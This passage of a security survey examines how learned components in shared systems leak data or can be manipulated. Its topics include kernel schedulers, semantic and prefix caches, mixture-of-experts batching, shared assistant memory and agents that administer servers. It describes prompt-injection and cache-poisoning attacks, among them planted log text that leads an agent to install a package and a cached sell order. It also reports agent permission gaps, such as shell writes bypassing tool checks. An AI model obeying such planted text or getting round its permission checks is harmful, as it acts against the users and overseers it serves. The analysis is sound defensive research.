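| Setting | When the tuner selects it | Batch throughput (thousands/s) | Database latency, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-slice | At least 99% busy, 400 microseconds or more per wakeup | 14.3 | 4,437 ms |
| Wake-boost | At least 99% busy, under 400 microseconds per wakeup | 4.5 | 4.3 ms |
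| Per-socket | Less busy | 10.5 | 36.2 ms |
| Linux default | Not part of Polymorph | 7.6 | 17.9 ms |

Polymorph improved on the Linux default by an average factor of 2.75 over six workloads, compared with 2.27 for the best single setting. It adapted to a new workload within 2.5 seconds.

An ordinary process can change both of the tuner's statistics, because it chooses when to compute and when to sleep. The tests used 11 processor threads. If all of them are busy, processor time per wakeup falls below 400 microseconds when there are more than 27,500 wakeups a second. Suppose a batch job is running under Long-slice and another tenant on the same processors starts 550 threads that each wake 50 times a second to do 10 microseconds of work. They use only about a quarter of one processor, but their 27,500 wakeups a second, added to the machine's other wakeups, are enough to make the tuner choose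 Wake-boost. In the tests, this setting gave the batch workload less than a third of the throughput it had under Long-slice.

An attacker could also push the tuner the other way, toward Long-slice. If a database produces only 10,000 wakeups a second, 11 endless loops would saturate the processors and raise the time per wakeup to about 1,100 microseconds. The tuner would classify the machine as running batch work and choose Long-slice, and database requests would then wait behind 20-millisecond slices. This database is quieter than the one in the table, so its delays might be much shorter than 4.4 seconds.

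Both examples are calculations from the published thresholds. Sysman and colleagues ran one workload at a time and did not test a hostile neighbour. The damage would be temporary, since the thresholds are fixed and the tuner reads fresh statistics every two seconds, so the attack is an adversarial input rather than poisoning. On a strict reading, the scheduler's tuner is hardly a learned component, because its thresholds came from past runs and do not change in response to new measurements.

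A process could probably tell which setting is active by timing how long it waits after each wakeup, and so learn whether its neighbours are doing batch work or serving short requests. This adds little to what an ordinary Linux process can usually find out, because the system publishes each processor's busy time and the total number of switches between threads.

### A page cache that learns from its results

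When the page cache is full, the kernel has to evict pages. Linux usually approximates a least-recently-used policy. Polymorph instead keeps pages in four lists and moves them between lists according to how often programs use them. Its parameters include the number of uses a page needs for promotion and the relative sizes of the lists.

Polymorph's tuner learns from its own measurements. It changes one parameter, measures how many pages the workload touches per second, and keeps the change only if this rate exceeds a fresh baseline by more than 4% twice in a row. On 11 production traces, Polymorph raised throughput by an average of 8.4% over Linux's usual rule, compared with 4.2% for the best fixed policy.

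A neighbour who slows down the shared disk at the right moments could distort the tuner's comparisons. Suppose the workload touches 100,000 pages a second with good parameters and would touch 96,000 with worse ones. If the neighbour's disk traffic reduces the baseline measurement to 90,000 and stops before the trial, the worse parameters appear 6.7% better. The attacker would have to do this twice in a row without seeing when the tuner measures. The tuner also returns to the best configuration if performance later falls below 95% of the best it has recorded, which limits how much harm a bad choice can do over time.

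A bad cache policy does less harm than a bad scheduler setting. In the trace that Sysman and colleagues highlight, the best of five fixed cache policies had about 50% more throughput than the worst, whereas the choice of scheduler setting changed database latency a thousandfold. Linux can also attach a separate cache_ext policy to each control group, a set of processes with its own memory limit. Tenants in different groups then do not share a policy, although they may still share a disk. Users of the same database usually do share a group, so their page accesses all count towards the tuner's score.

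Like a database's cache, the page cache can reveal what other users have recently read, even without any learning. A learned prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it, might also reveal the order in which they read it. *Neural Storage Driver* (Aydin, 2026) proposed one for Linux in July. It records the order in which programs tend to read the parts of a file, and loads the part it predicts they will read next. Aydin reports that one type of database search took 18.8% less time. If several users shared these records, one user could read a file in an unusual order to make the kernel load useless data for the others. A user might also read one part of the file and then time a read of another, to find out whether somebody had read them in that order. Both attacks depend on how the prefetcher separates its records, and Aydin's proposal tests neither.

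### What the eBPF verifier does not check

Before an eBPF program can run, the verifier follows the paths the program could take. It rejects a program that might access memory outside the permitted areas or that might never finish. These checks prevent a faulty policy from corrupting the kernel's memory or hanging inside it, but they do not test whether the policy's decisions are fair or even sensible.

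A scheduler that makes each decision in microseconds can still leave a service waiting for seconds. In the Polymorph tests, one of the fixed sched_ext policies had a 99th-percentile database latency of over ten seconds, compared with 18 milliseconds for the Linux default. The verifier had accepted the policy because nothing in the program was unsafe.

Another policy shows how a verified program can be unfair. For comparison with Polymorph, Sysman and colleagues had an AI agent write a scheduler from scratch and score its attempts on four workloads. The resulting scheduler improved on the Linux default by a factor of 3.95, compared with Polymorph's 3.08. Part of the gain came from nearly stopping threads that computed briefly and then slept, whose work did not count toward the score. On a shared machine, those threads could belong to another customer.

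The verifier also examines a program when the kernel loads it, while a learned policy may get new parameters afterwards. Polymorph's policy rejects invalid values, but Long-slice, the setting that made the database so slow, is valid. An attacker without administrator rights cannot load a policy, but can still influence the existing one if it reads numbers that any process can change.

The sched_ext interface has one run-time protection. If a scheduler fails or leaves runnable tasks stalled, the kernel removes it and returns to the default scheduler. This catches complete starvation, but a policy can treat one tenant much worse than another without stalling any task long enough to trigger the removal.

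### Venus and the flooded audit log

*No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027) presents Venus, a scheduler that uses learning to protect a security mechanism. Venus is designed for systems that record which process opened which file, started which program or contacted which address. Investigators use these records to reconstruct an attack. The kernel puts each event in a buffer, which a logging program empties. If events arrive faster than the logging program can handle them, the buffer overflows and some events are lost.

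An attacker without special privileges can deliberately make the log lose events. In one demonstration, five threads flooded the log by scanning a system directory. Meanwhile, the attacker compressed a folder of secret files, uploaded it to another computer and replaced a maintenance script with a malicious one. The log lost nearly all events during the attack, so investigators could not have seen the theft in it.

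Venus limits how fast such a program can run. It has one main queue and three others, each with a minimum waiting time between runs. After a task runs, a small neural network receives 11 numbers about the task and the state of the log, including how much processor time the task has used, how often it gives up the processor, how many events it generates, how many events the log has lost and how much buffer space is free. The network predicts the reward for putting the task in each of the four queues, and Venus picks the queue with the highest predicted reward.

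Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from the results of its choices. One part of the reward is minus the share of events lost in the next cycle, so losing 200 of 1,000 events costs 0.2. Without another term, the network could avoid losses by slowing everything down. The other part therefore rewards less idle time:

idle slices before / (idle slices before + idle slices after + 1)

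If the number of idle slices falls from 4 to 1, this part of the reward is 4/6. The team trained the network on ordinary development work and web browsing, with regular bursts of file scanning, then fixed its weights before testing.

Venus lost no events in any of the tests. In the heaviest file-scanning test, the open-source logger Sysdig lost 39% of events under the Linux default scheduler and more than 98% under two other schedulers. But with Sysdig, the two heaviest tests took on average 49% longer under Venus than under the default scheduler, which was faster because it lost events.

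Mao and colleagues also tested a version that kept the queues but replaced the network with fixed thresholds on each task's rate of system calls (requests to the kernel). This version also lost no events in the stress tests. The full version was 12% faster on average with Sysdig and less than 1% faster with eAudit, another logger. The queues therefore seem to provide most of the protection, and the network mainly improves speed. The comparison somewhat favors the fixed thresholds, because the team tuned them on the test workloads, which the network had never seen.

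### Can an ordinary user mislead Venus?

Mao and colleagues argue that the model would be difficult to attack. An attacker would have to control the trusted training environment to poison the model. An evasion attack, in which an adversarial input makes the model choose the wrong queue, would require the attacker to see the whole logging system and predict the kernel's decisions.

The argument about poisoning holds as long as the weights stay fixed, because an ordinary user who arrives after training cannot change them. But an operator who trains Venus on a live shared server, or retrains it when the workload changes, would include users' behaviour in the training data. PACE and PIPA both did their damage during training or retraining, using only valid queries.

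The argument about evasion is weaker, because a user directly controls many of the network's inputs by choosing how often a process sleeps, wakes other processes or makes system calls. Any load that overflows the buffer is also enough for the attack, so the attacker does not need to produce one particular decision.

Attacks on other learned components have required less knowledge than their designers might have expected. The duplicate-key attack on ALEX needed only a key within the existing range, and randomly chosen insertions often slowed ALEX as much as carefully chosen ones. PACE imitated a hidden model well enough to choose harmful queries. Venus's source code is public, so an attacker could train a copy and look for loads that make it lose events. An attack that works on the copy might fail on the target machine because the weights would differ, and Venus has no equivalent of EXPLAIN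 for checking the result.

Mao and colleagues' own experiments show that unfamiliar loads can cause similar networks to fail. A version that received no information about the state of the log handled 50 file-scanning processes, the number used in training, but lost 55% of events with 288. Another version, with shorter waiting times, trained successfully but lost up to 69% of events in testing. Neither failure required knowledge of the system's internal state. The full version passed the same tests, which is good evidence that it can withstand simple floods, but the team did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the model.

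Such an attacker may be able to exploit a time-saving shortcut in Venus, which skips the network if a task's event count and its number of voluntary pauses have changed by less than a set amount since the previous cycle. According to the published formula, an increase of up to a third counts as no change. A process that starts with few events and increases them by 30% each cycle would exceed 100 times its original rate after 18 cycles without triggering a new decision. It could do this by monitoring only its own behaviour. This would fail if the software compares each count with the count at the last decision rather than in the previous cycle, or if random variation triggers a decision along the way.

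The assumption that users cannot see the state of the log may also be too strong. Queue placement affects how long a process waits, so the process's delays carry some information about the log. With Sysdig, messages that needed a reply took 2.2 to 2.6 times as long as under the default scheduler, and with eAudit about 20 times as long, though still under 0.3 milliseconds. A user whose process behaves steadily but suddenly waits longer might infer that other users have filled the buffer. Mao and colleagues did not measure how reliable this inference would be.

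A flood can also harm other users without fooling the network. In one test, with a web server flooding the log in the background, the Redis database received 98% less processor time than under the default scheduler. Redis also makes many system calls, so Venus slowed it down to protect the log. The same policy helped some programs with few events, by up to 39%. Venus guarantees that every task eventually runs, but with four queues and the waiting times used in the tests, a task could still take about 20,000 times as long as it would if all tasks took equal turns, though measured slowdowns were far smaller. The version with fixed thresholds uses the same queues and might well slow Redis just as much, so this harm may come from the decision to protect the log rather than from the model.

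## Language models inside shared services

An error by Venus makes a program wait longer but does not change its output. A service built on a language model can give a user a false answer or take a wrong action on the user's behalf. Its mistakes therefore threaten integrity, meaning the correctness of data and results, as well as speed and privacy.

Language models fall outside Schuster and colleagues' definition of a learned system, but the services that run them share caches, batches and sometimes memories between users to save money or effort. Each of these lets one user's input affect another user's result.

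### How a semantic cache matches questions

A semantic cache reuses an earlier answer when a new question means roughly the same thing, which avoids running the language model again. An embedding model, a neural network trained on text, turns each question into a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. The cache usually compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

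similarity = (a1b1 + a2b2 + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but an invented example needs only two. Suppose somebody has asked whether aspirin is safe for children, and this question's embedding is (4, 3). The cache counts a similarity of 0.8 or more as a match, or "hit":

| New question | Embedding | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can children take aspirin? | (3, 4) | 0.96 | Hit |
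| Can dogs take aspirin? | (5, 0) | 0.80 | Hit |
| How much does aspirin cost? | (0, 5) | 0.60 | Miss |

After a hit, the cache returns the stored answer, so the dog's owner gets advice about children. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this mistake, but the model would then have to run more often.

*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes GPTCache, the largest open-source semantic cache. It picks a few candidates by their embeddings, then checks them with a second, more accurate model, using a default threshold of 0.8. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer simpler caches to their cloud customers. A company can switch one on for its chatbot, whose users then share it. Most of the savings come from sharing, because one person rarely asks the same thing twice.

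### Serving an attacker's answer to someone else

An attacker could poison the cache for the question "What is the highest mountain in the world?" by sending the same question followed by "introduce Mount Fuji". The language model writes about Mount Fuji, and the cache stores this answer under the attacker's whole text. Most of that text is the original question, so the two embeddings are close. In tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, texts built this way had an average similarity of 0.87 to the target question, although the attacker knew nothing about the embedding model. When the next user asks the original question, the cache returns the answer about Mount Fuji.

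The attack is an adversarial input whose result the cache stores and serves to other users, so researchers call it cache poisoning. It does not retrain the embedding model.

The attack fails while the cache holds an honest user's entry for the same question, because that entry's similarity of 1 is higher than the attacker's 0.87. The attacker can either wait for the entry to expire or force it out with new entries. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest first, so about 1,000 unrelated questions would force it out. Alibaba's cache deletes entries after ten seconds by default, which gives the attacker frequent opportunities, but the attacker would have to send at least 8,640 requests a day to keep one poisoned answer in place.

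Three teams published attacks on semantic caches in 2026. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harmful instruction on an unrelated topic and added a string of words that a search program chose to move its embedding close to that of the target question. The search ran on a public embedding model, and the result often worked on other models too. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning as part of a wider study of caches for language models.

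| Target | Wu, Wang and colleagues: victim gets the attacker's answer | Zhang, Liu and colleagues: victim's question hits the attacker's entry | Wu, Ying and colleagues: poisoned hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 78–94% | 83–87% | 75% |
| Amazon | 76–87% | 78–81% | Not reported |
| Microsoft | 85–91% | 87–88% | Not reported |
| Alibaba | 77–93% | Not reported | Not reported |

The cloud tests used the companies' real caching features, but Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated the other users. For each attempt, they drew a target and 1,000 cached questions at random from large public collections, so few of the cached questions probably resembled the target. In a separate test, the attack succeeded less often when the cached questions were very similar to the target. Popular questions may therefore be harder to poison than the targets in the cloud tests, because other users keep adding honest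 entries for them.

Victims can receive the poisoned answer even if they word the question differently from the attacker. In one test, a language model rephrased 20 target questions in 20 ways each. On GPTCache, 95.7% of the rephrased questions received the poisoned answer when the attacker had copied the original question. The rate was 70% when the attacker had tuned the text to match the original question more closely.

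A semantic cache can also store the actions of an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command. Zhang, Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with a trading agent connected to GPTCache. The attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the cache matched the question to the planted entry, and the agent placed the order from that user's account. This was one laboratory case study, but it shows that a cache hit can be more dangerous than a misleading document, because it skips the language model that might have rejected the misleading content.

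### Wrong answers without an attacker

Questions from honest users can also hit the wrong entry, as the aspirin example shows. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, replayed real prompts through a cache with a threshold of 0.90. Nearly 64,000 of the prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Of the hits among these, 84.2% were invalid, meaning the benchmark did not class the two prompts as equivalent. The invalid share was 85.8% for search queries and 46.7% for classification tasks.

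These figures come from one embedding model, and 0.90 may be a stricter threshold for another. But they suggest that some caches give many wrong answers even without an attacker. An operator who measures only the cache's hit rate would count these errors as savings.

The attacker's text usually combines a version of the target question with something extra, so the same team's defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new question than the whole was. In the mountain example, deleting "introduce Mount Fuji" would raise the similarity from about 0.87 to 1. Deleting part of an honest rephrasing usually lowers the similarity. A second check estimates whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, so that harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" do not count as attacks.

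In tests, three kinds of attack succeeded between 30.0% and 91.6% of the time without a defence. The defence reduced this to between 0.6% and 2.6%, but also rejected about 5% of valid hits. An attacker who knew the victim's exact question and tuned the text against the defence still succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7%.

Such results depend greatly on the attacks that researchers choose, as tests of an earlier defence show. *LaCache* (2026) reports that no attack got through in tests with one kind of prompt injection, in which the text tells the model to ignore the question and print something else. In the tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, LaCache blocked only 37% to 39% of attacks of two more fluent kinds. It compares the start of a newly generated answer with the stored one, so a false answer with similar wording can pass.

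### What response times reveal

A user who can recognise a cache hit learns that somebody recently asked a similar question. Hits are easy to recognise if the language model takes two seconds to answer and the cache takes a twentieth of a second. Zhang, Liu and colleagues used response times to check whether their poisoned entries were working. They repeated identical requests to measure how long a guaranteed hit takes, and added random text to other requests to measure how long a guaranteed miss takes. They then classified each new response as a hit or a miss according to which group's response times it resembled.

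The stored answer may reveal more than the timing does. If it repeats a name or a diagnosis from the earlier question, the second user can read it.

The prefix cache shows how much can leak through sharing alone, because it matches text exactly and involves no learned judgement of similarity. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Cache Sharing in LLM serving system* explains that a model's intermediate results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two requests that begin with the same words therefore have the same intermediate results up to the first difference. A prefix cache stores these results and reuses them for any request with the same beginning, but the model still writes a new answer.

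The answer starts sooner after a cache hit, which reveals that somebody has already sent a prompt with the same beginning. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used timing measurements on prefix and semantic caches to infer other users' prompts, as well as system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. Prefix caching is now common. Wu, Ying and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google's Gemini turn it on by default for programs that use their models. The timing reveals another customer's text only if the provider shares the cache between customers.

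Partial matches can help an attacker guess long prompts. Suppose a prompt has ten unknown words, each from a list of 1,000. Guessing them all at once could take 10^30 attempts. If the cache matches one word at a time, the attacker can find the first word, then the second, and so on, in at most 10,000 attempts. A cache that stores text in larger blocks makes this harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly. The attacker's guesses also enter the cache, so a later test may detect the attacker's own activity, as with Bao.

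Exact matching can fail too, but engineers know how to fix it. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, labeled stored text with a hash function that was not designed to resist attackers. Wu, Ying and colleagues searched for different texts with the same label for about 30 minutes on two processor cores, then hit the wrong entry in every test. They recommended adding randomness or using a cryptographic hash, and vLLM has adopted fixes.

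A semantic cache cannot use the same repair, because a cryptographic hash gives similar texts unrelated labels and so removes the similarity that the cache needs. Scrambling keys causes the same problem for the classifier in a learned Bloom filter. As a partial remedy, Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a secret string to each question before computing its embedding, but this lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

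A cache that reused answers only for identical questions would still leak information through timing. The embedding model adds the risk of poisoning, because attacks that disguise one text as another would not work against an exact-match cache that used a strong hash.

### Requests that compete for experts

Users who share no stored answers can still affect one another if a service runs their requests in the same batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of several smaller networks called experts. A learned router sends each token to one or a few of them, which reduces the computation per token. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from each batch.

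Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has two experts with room for two tokens each, and two users each send two tokens that the router would assign to expert 1. If the router assigns places in batch order, the first user's tokens fill expert 1. The second user's tokens then go to expert 2 or skip the layer, depending on the design, which may change the second user's answer. An attacker who knows which tokens the router sends to expert 1 can fill it deliberately.

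*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) presents an attack of this kind. A request near the end of a batch is the most exposed, since more tokens come before it and can take its places. When the target request always came first, the paper's random search for harmful neighbouring requests no longer caused errors. Being first does not fully protect a request if the model sends each token to more than one expert.

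A second attack uses the competition to read another user's text. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) targets models in which each expert chooses the tokens that score highest for it across the whole batch. The attacker already knows the beginning of the victim's message and wants the next token. The attack works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker adds a long padding text, which increases the number of places each expert has.
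2. The attacker sends other texts that strongly attract one expert, so that only one place is left.
3. The attacker sends the known beginning of the message followed by a guess at the next token.
4. If the guess is right, the two tokens have the same score and tie for the last place. The tie affects the output that the attacker receives for the guess, which confirms it.

Each new guess requires the victim's message to be in the batch again. That is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but a stranger's request to a public service may run only once. The attacker would also have to get their own input into the same batch and control the competition from other users' tokens.

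Both attacks date from 2024, and both require a limit on how many tokens each expert can process, so that some tokens miss their chosen expert. This competition does not arise in a model without experts, or in one that sends every token to its chosen expert regardless of load. In the second kind of model, popular experts may take longer, so users could still slow one another down.

### Memory that several users share

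Some assistants save notes during a conversation and load them in later ones. If several people share the notes, any of them may be able to change what the assistant tells the others. For example, an employee could tell a company's assistant that a supplier has a new bank account. The assistant saves this in a note and a week later gives the account number to a colleague who wants to pay the supplier, even though both employees used the assistant only as the company allows.

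A false note does not expire after ten seconds, and it may affect many different questions. But the attack requires more steps than cache poisoning does. The assistant must save the note, retrieve it for the colleague's question and rely on it. If these steps succeed 80%, 50% and 60% of the time, the whole attack works 24% of the time. A high success rate for saving notes is therefore weak evidence of the final harm.

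Zhang, Yao and colleagues cite AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, as a related threat. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe memory poisoning as tampering with a store that has no integrity protection. They tested three coding agents made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These agents save a record of each session so the user can resume it. When the researchers inserted a forged entry into the record, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user.

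That is good evidence that these agents trust their own records too much. It is weaker evidence about shared assistants, because a coding agent normally serves one developer, and forging an entry in a file is different from getting an assistant to save one.

Users can also post false information on a conventional shared notice board or company wiki. A wiki usually records who made each change, and the company can restrict who edits it. An assistant that turns conversation into notes may let everyone who can talk to it edit those notes.

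### Agents that read logs

Companies can use agents to run servers and investigate faults. These agents read logs and other measurements, much of which outsiders can influence. For instance, a web server often logs the address of each failed request. An attacker can request a nonexistent page whose address includes the claim that installing a certain package will fix the fault. An agent investigating the failed requests may read this claim and install the package.

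A fixed rule might restart the server after 100 errors in a minute. An outsider could trigger the restart by sending 100 bad requests, but could not make the rule install anything. A language-model agent can choose from many more actions, and text that an attacker puts in the logs may influence which one it chooses. A human administrator might also follow false advice in a log entry, but probably not every time.

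Li, Huang and colleagues explain why such text is hard to contain. The system prompt, the user's request, the contents of files and the output of tools all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Any commands the model produces run with the full authority of the user who started the agent. The paper's title compares this to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor. Approval prompts and sandboxes, which restrict what a whole program can reach, can narrow the agent's authority but do not create separate levels inside it.

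The team checked agents for 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks and judged that 65 were missing, most of them protections. These judgements were based on documentation, source code and earlier research, so the team tested 25 of them on the three coding agents. Sixteen results matched the analysis and seven made it more precise. In the other two, a mechanism judged missing existed in a weak form.

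Several results matter for an agent that administers servers. An agent could use a shell command to write a file that its file tool had refused to write, because the check applied only to the file tool. Secondary agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them, and stopping a task could leave its process running. One safeguard used a second model to review an agent's requests for permission, but the agent controlled some of the text that the reviewer read, so an attacker who misled the agent might also mislead the reviewer.

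The experiments tested whether boundaries hold. They show that a misled agent could do serious damage, but they did not measure how often false log entries would mislead an agent.

### A language model that plans kernel operations

IntentOS, a research version of Linux, would put a language model closer to the kernel than these agents are. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program makes a request in ordinary language, such as to create a second process that copies a file. A language model outside the kernel turns the request into a plan of small kernel operations. Planning can take tens of seconds, while an ordinary system call takes microseconds or milliseconds, so the kernel stores plans for common requests and reuses them without calling the model. In one test, optimised plans reduced the time to create processes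 by up to 17.55%.

Before each operation, the IntentOS kernel checks the values that the plan supplies and whether the program has permission, so the kernel's safety does not depend on the model. These checks are a much stronger boundary than instructions in a prompt. A plan that tries to stop another user's process should fail, whether the model made a mistake or an attacker wrote the plan.

The checks cannot establish that a plan does what the program requested. A program that requests a copy of a file may also have permission to delete it, so a wrong plan could delete the file and still pass the checks. If several users shared stored plans and the kernel matched their requests by meaning, an attacker might plant such a plan for someone else, as in a semantic cache. Storing each user's plans separately would prevent this, but users would then have to wait for the model to plan requests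 that others had already made.

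## Why access control and isolation do not stop the leakage

Like IntentOS's stored plans, learned components in databases involve a choice between keeping users separate and saving time by sharing. Schuster and colleagues claim that sharing a learned component always leaks some data. The argument starts from noninterference and is sound, but it proves less than it seems to.

### A formal definition of noninterference

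Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) informally explains it as requiring that untrusted users see the same system behavior whatever sensitive inputs the system receives from others.

To state this for two users, let D and D′ be two possible histories of a system, including all its stored data and past requests. The two histories agree on everything that user B may see and differ only in what belongs to user A. Let V(x, D) be everything B observes after sending the requests x. The system has noninterference if, for every such pair of histories, every x and every set of observations S,

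Pr[V(x, D) ∈ S] = Pr[V(x, D′) ∈ S]

*Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of this kind for machine learning. The definition compares probabilities because the same request can produce different observations each time.

Whether a learned index meets the definition depends on what V includes. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) gives a simpler version for programs without randomness, in which two runs that start with the same public data must end with the same public data. B's lookup returns the same record in both runs, so a learned index passes this test unless V also includes the response time.

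In the seven-key table, for example, B's lookup of key 32 takes longer if A has added 33, 34 and 35 than if A has added 2, 3 and 4.

The small B-tree also fails noninterference, because adding 33, 34 and 35 creates a new level and adding 2, 3 and 4 does not. Noninterference is therefore too strict to distinguish a learned index from a non-learned one. The two differ in how often other users' keys change B's waiting time, and by how much. With 100 keys to a page, few small sets of insertions would add a level to a B-tree.

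### The argument from shared learning

A shared component is useful to B because it has adapted to data from other users, including A. This adaptation shortens B's wait. The wait B observes therefore depends on A's data, which violates noninterference.

The first premise is true of almost any useful shared model, although B may learn only that somebody has been using the system. The premise compares what happened with what would have happened if A's data had been different, and the definition covers every possible pair of histories, including those in which A sent no queries. For example, a query optimiser might learn from A that a certain type of join is slow on large tables. If it would have learned the same from any realistic workload, A's particular queries made no difference to B, but they still helped compared with a history in which A sent none.

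The second premise can fail because a changed prediction doesn't always change the wait, such as when an optimiser chooses the same plan as before. Noise from other activity does not restore noninterference, because the probabilities still differ slightly, but it makes the difference harder to detect. B may not have time to average out the noise before the next retraining changes the model.

Even when both premises hold, it follows only that some information leaks. The seven-key table leaves 32 numbers between 1 and 39 unused, so A could have added any of 4,960 sets of three keys. Identifying the right set takes about 12.3 bits of information. If B can distinguish four lengths of search, one lookup reveals at most two bits, and many different sets would produce the same wait.

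Even a single bit can matter, as in the bank analyst example. The timing attacks on Bao and the PGM-index are more informative than the general argument because they show what kind of information an attacker can get from a particular system.

### Access control and process isolation

Access control decides which records a query may return. This keeps A's data private from B as long as the data can reach B only through returned records, but conventional databases already have other routes. *RLS Side Channels* (Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison, 2023) studies row-level security, in which the database adds a filter to every query to remove rows that the user may not see.

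In one example, several clinics share a table of patients, and doctors may see only their own clinic's patients. A doctor who searches for a patient of another clinic gets an empty result. To save time, PostgreSQL may look up the name in its index first and apply the access filter only to the matching rows. Checking a hidden row takes measurable time, so the empty result arrives later if the patient exists. The attack worked against PostgreSQL and SQL Server databases in Amazon's cloud, even from a machine in a different data centre. Applying the filter first would prevent the attack, but the database would usually have to check every row in the table.

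Access control is even less suited to a trained model. The training process reads all the rows with the database's own authority, and the resulting model contains no rows to filter. For example, the slope of the line through the seven keys is a ratio of two sums over all seven, so the database cannot let B use the slope while withholding A's contribution.

Process isolation does not stop the leakage for a different reason. An operating system gives each process memory that other processes cannot normally read. This separates A's program from B's, but if both connect to the same database, the model is in the database's memory and serves both. Moving the programs to separate virtual machines would not help, because their requests would still train the same model.

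Some cloud databases run in a secure enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. Du, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Learned Indexes*, point out that the operator can still see which memory locations a query touches and how much data it reads, which is sometimes enough to reconstruct much of the data. Even without this leak, an enclave would not protect A and B from each other, because it separates the database from the operator, and A and B are both ordinary users of that database.

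Flushing the model between users, as processors do with branch predictors, would be too slow for a database.

### Constant and rounded response times

A system could hold every answer until a fixed time has passed, which is called a constant-time response. B would then learn nothing from the timing, provided that even the slowest request finishes within the limit. The delay this adds depends on the gap between fast and slow requests.

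For an index, the added delay can be small. If each level of a PGM-index takes 100 nanoseconds, a database that always waited long enough for five levels would add 300 nanoseconds to each lookup in a two-level index. Few users would notice, but the learned index might then be no faster than a B-tree, leaving only its smaller size as an advantage.

For Bao, the gap is many seconds. Marcus and colleagues report that on one type of cloud machine, 99% of queries finished within 130 seconds with PostgreSQL's own optimiser and within 20 seconds with Bao. If every answer were held back until 20 seconds had passed, a two-second query would take ten times as long, and any query that took longer than 20 seconds would still stand out.

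Dar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a database without a machine-learned model. When each key is unique, a search matches one row or none, and they could make both cases take the same time with little loss of speed. But when many rows can share a key, hiding the number of matches means slowing down every search that matches only a few. They recommend against using row-level security on keys that multiple rows can share.

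The server can process other requests while it holds back a finished answer, so the work that the model saves might still let a company use fewer machines. But users would lose the faster answers that were probably the main reason for installing the model.

An alternative that adds less delay is to round each response time up to the next value on a short list, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 seconds. With eight possible values, one response reveals at most three bits, and answers that originally took more than a second take at most twice as long. If the original times are spread evenly over this doubling scale, responses take about 44% longer on average. Rounding hides the difference between five seconds and seven, which both become eight, but not the difference between a good plan that takes two seconds and a bad one that takes 60. Adding random delays instead would be weaker, because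 an attacker can repeat a request and average them out.

### Separate models and public training data

Training one model per tenant removes the first premise, because the model that serves B has never adapted to A's data. Auto-WLM compared separate training with training across Redshift clusters and found that separate training does not always reduce accuracy.

Wutschitz and colleagues found the same with language models. They treated scientists as users who could read only the articles they had written, and measured the perplexity of versions of GPT-3 on article abstracts. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. On 50 abstracts from Elsevier journals, with the first 10% of each given, perplexity was 10.6 for the public model, 10.4 after training on everybody's articles, and 8.5 for models trained only on the articles that each abstract's authors could read.

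Separate models become impractical when permissions overlap. A document that only users A and B may read can be used to train a model for them, but not one that also serves user C. In the worst case, every group of users needs its own model. Ten users can form 1,023 groups, and 20 can form more than a million. The problem is worse for employees of one company, whose permissions are detailed and overlap, than for tenants of a cloud database, who normally share no rows.

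When permissions overlap, Wutschitz and colleagues prefer to train the model only on public data and let it fetch private documents when it answers a question, after checking the user's permissions. This reached a perplexity of 8.42 on the same 50 abstracts with a single model. A database might similarly train a running-time predictor on public benchmarks and give it the tenant's own recent running times as inputs. The inputs need as much care as the training data, because the output of a model like Bao that takes account of the shared cache would still depend on what other users read.

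Operators could also train on the data of tenants who consent in return for better predictions. But a tenant's queries are often about its own customers, who may not have consented.

These measures do not stop a learned index on a shared table from leaking information. To predict the position of a tenant's key, the model has to reflect how many smaller keys the table holds, no matter who owns them. The alternative is a separate index for each tenant, which usually means separate tables or databases. Dar and colleagues describe clinics that were advised to do this before row-level security became available, although it required more computing and administration.

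Separate models would probably hurt new tenants most, because they have few past queries to train on. Measurements of this harm in databases, caches or indexes are hard to find. The Redshift engineers' comparison covers only one kind of prediction and does not show how long a new cluster takes to catch up.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows users to share a model but limits how much any one record can affect it. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ differ by one record. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set of possible models O,

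Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

A common variant adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures. With ε = 0, the probabilities must be equal. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this is the same as noninterference if users can read the data they contribute. But such a model cannot learn anything from private data, so a useful model needs a larger ε.

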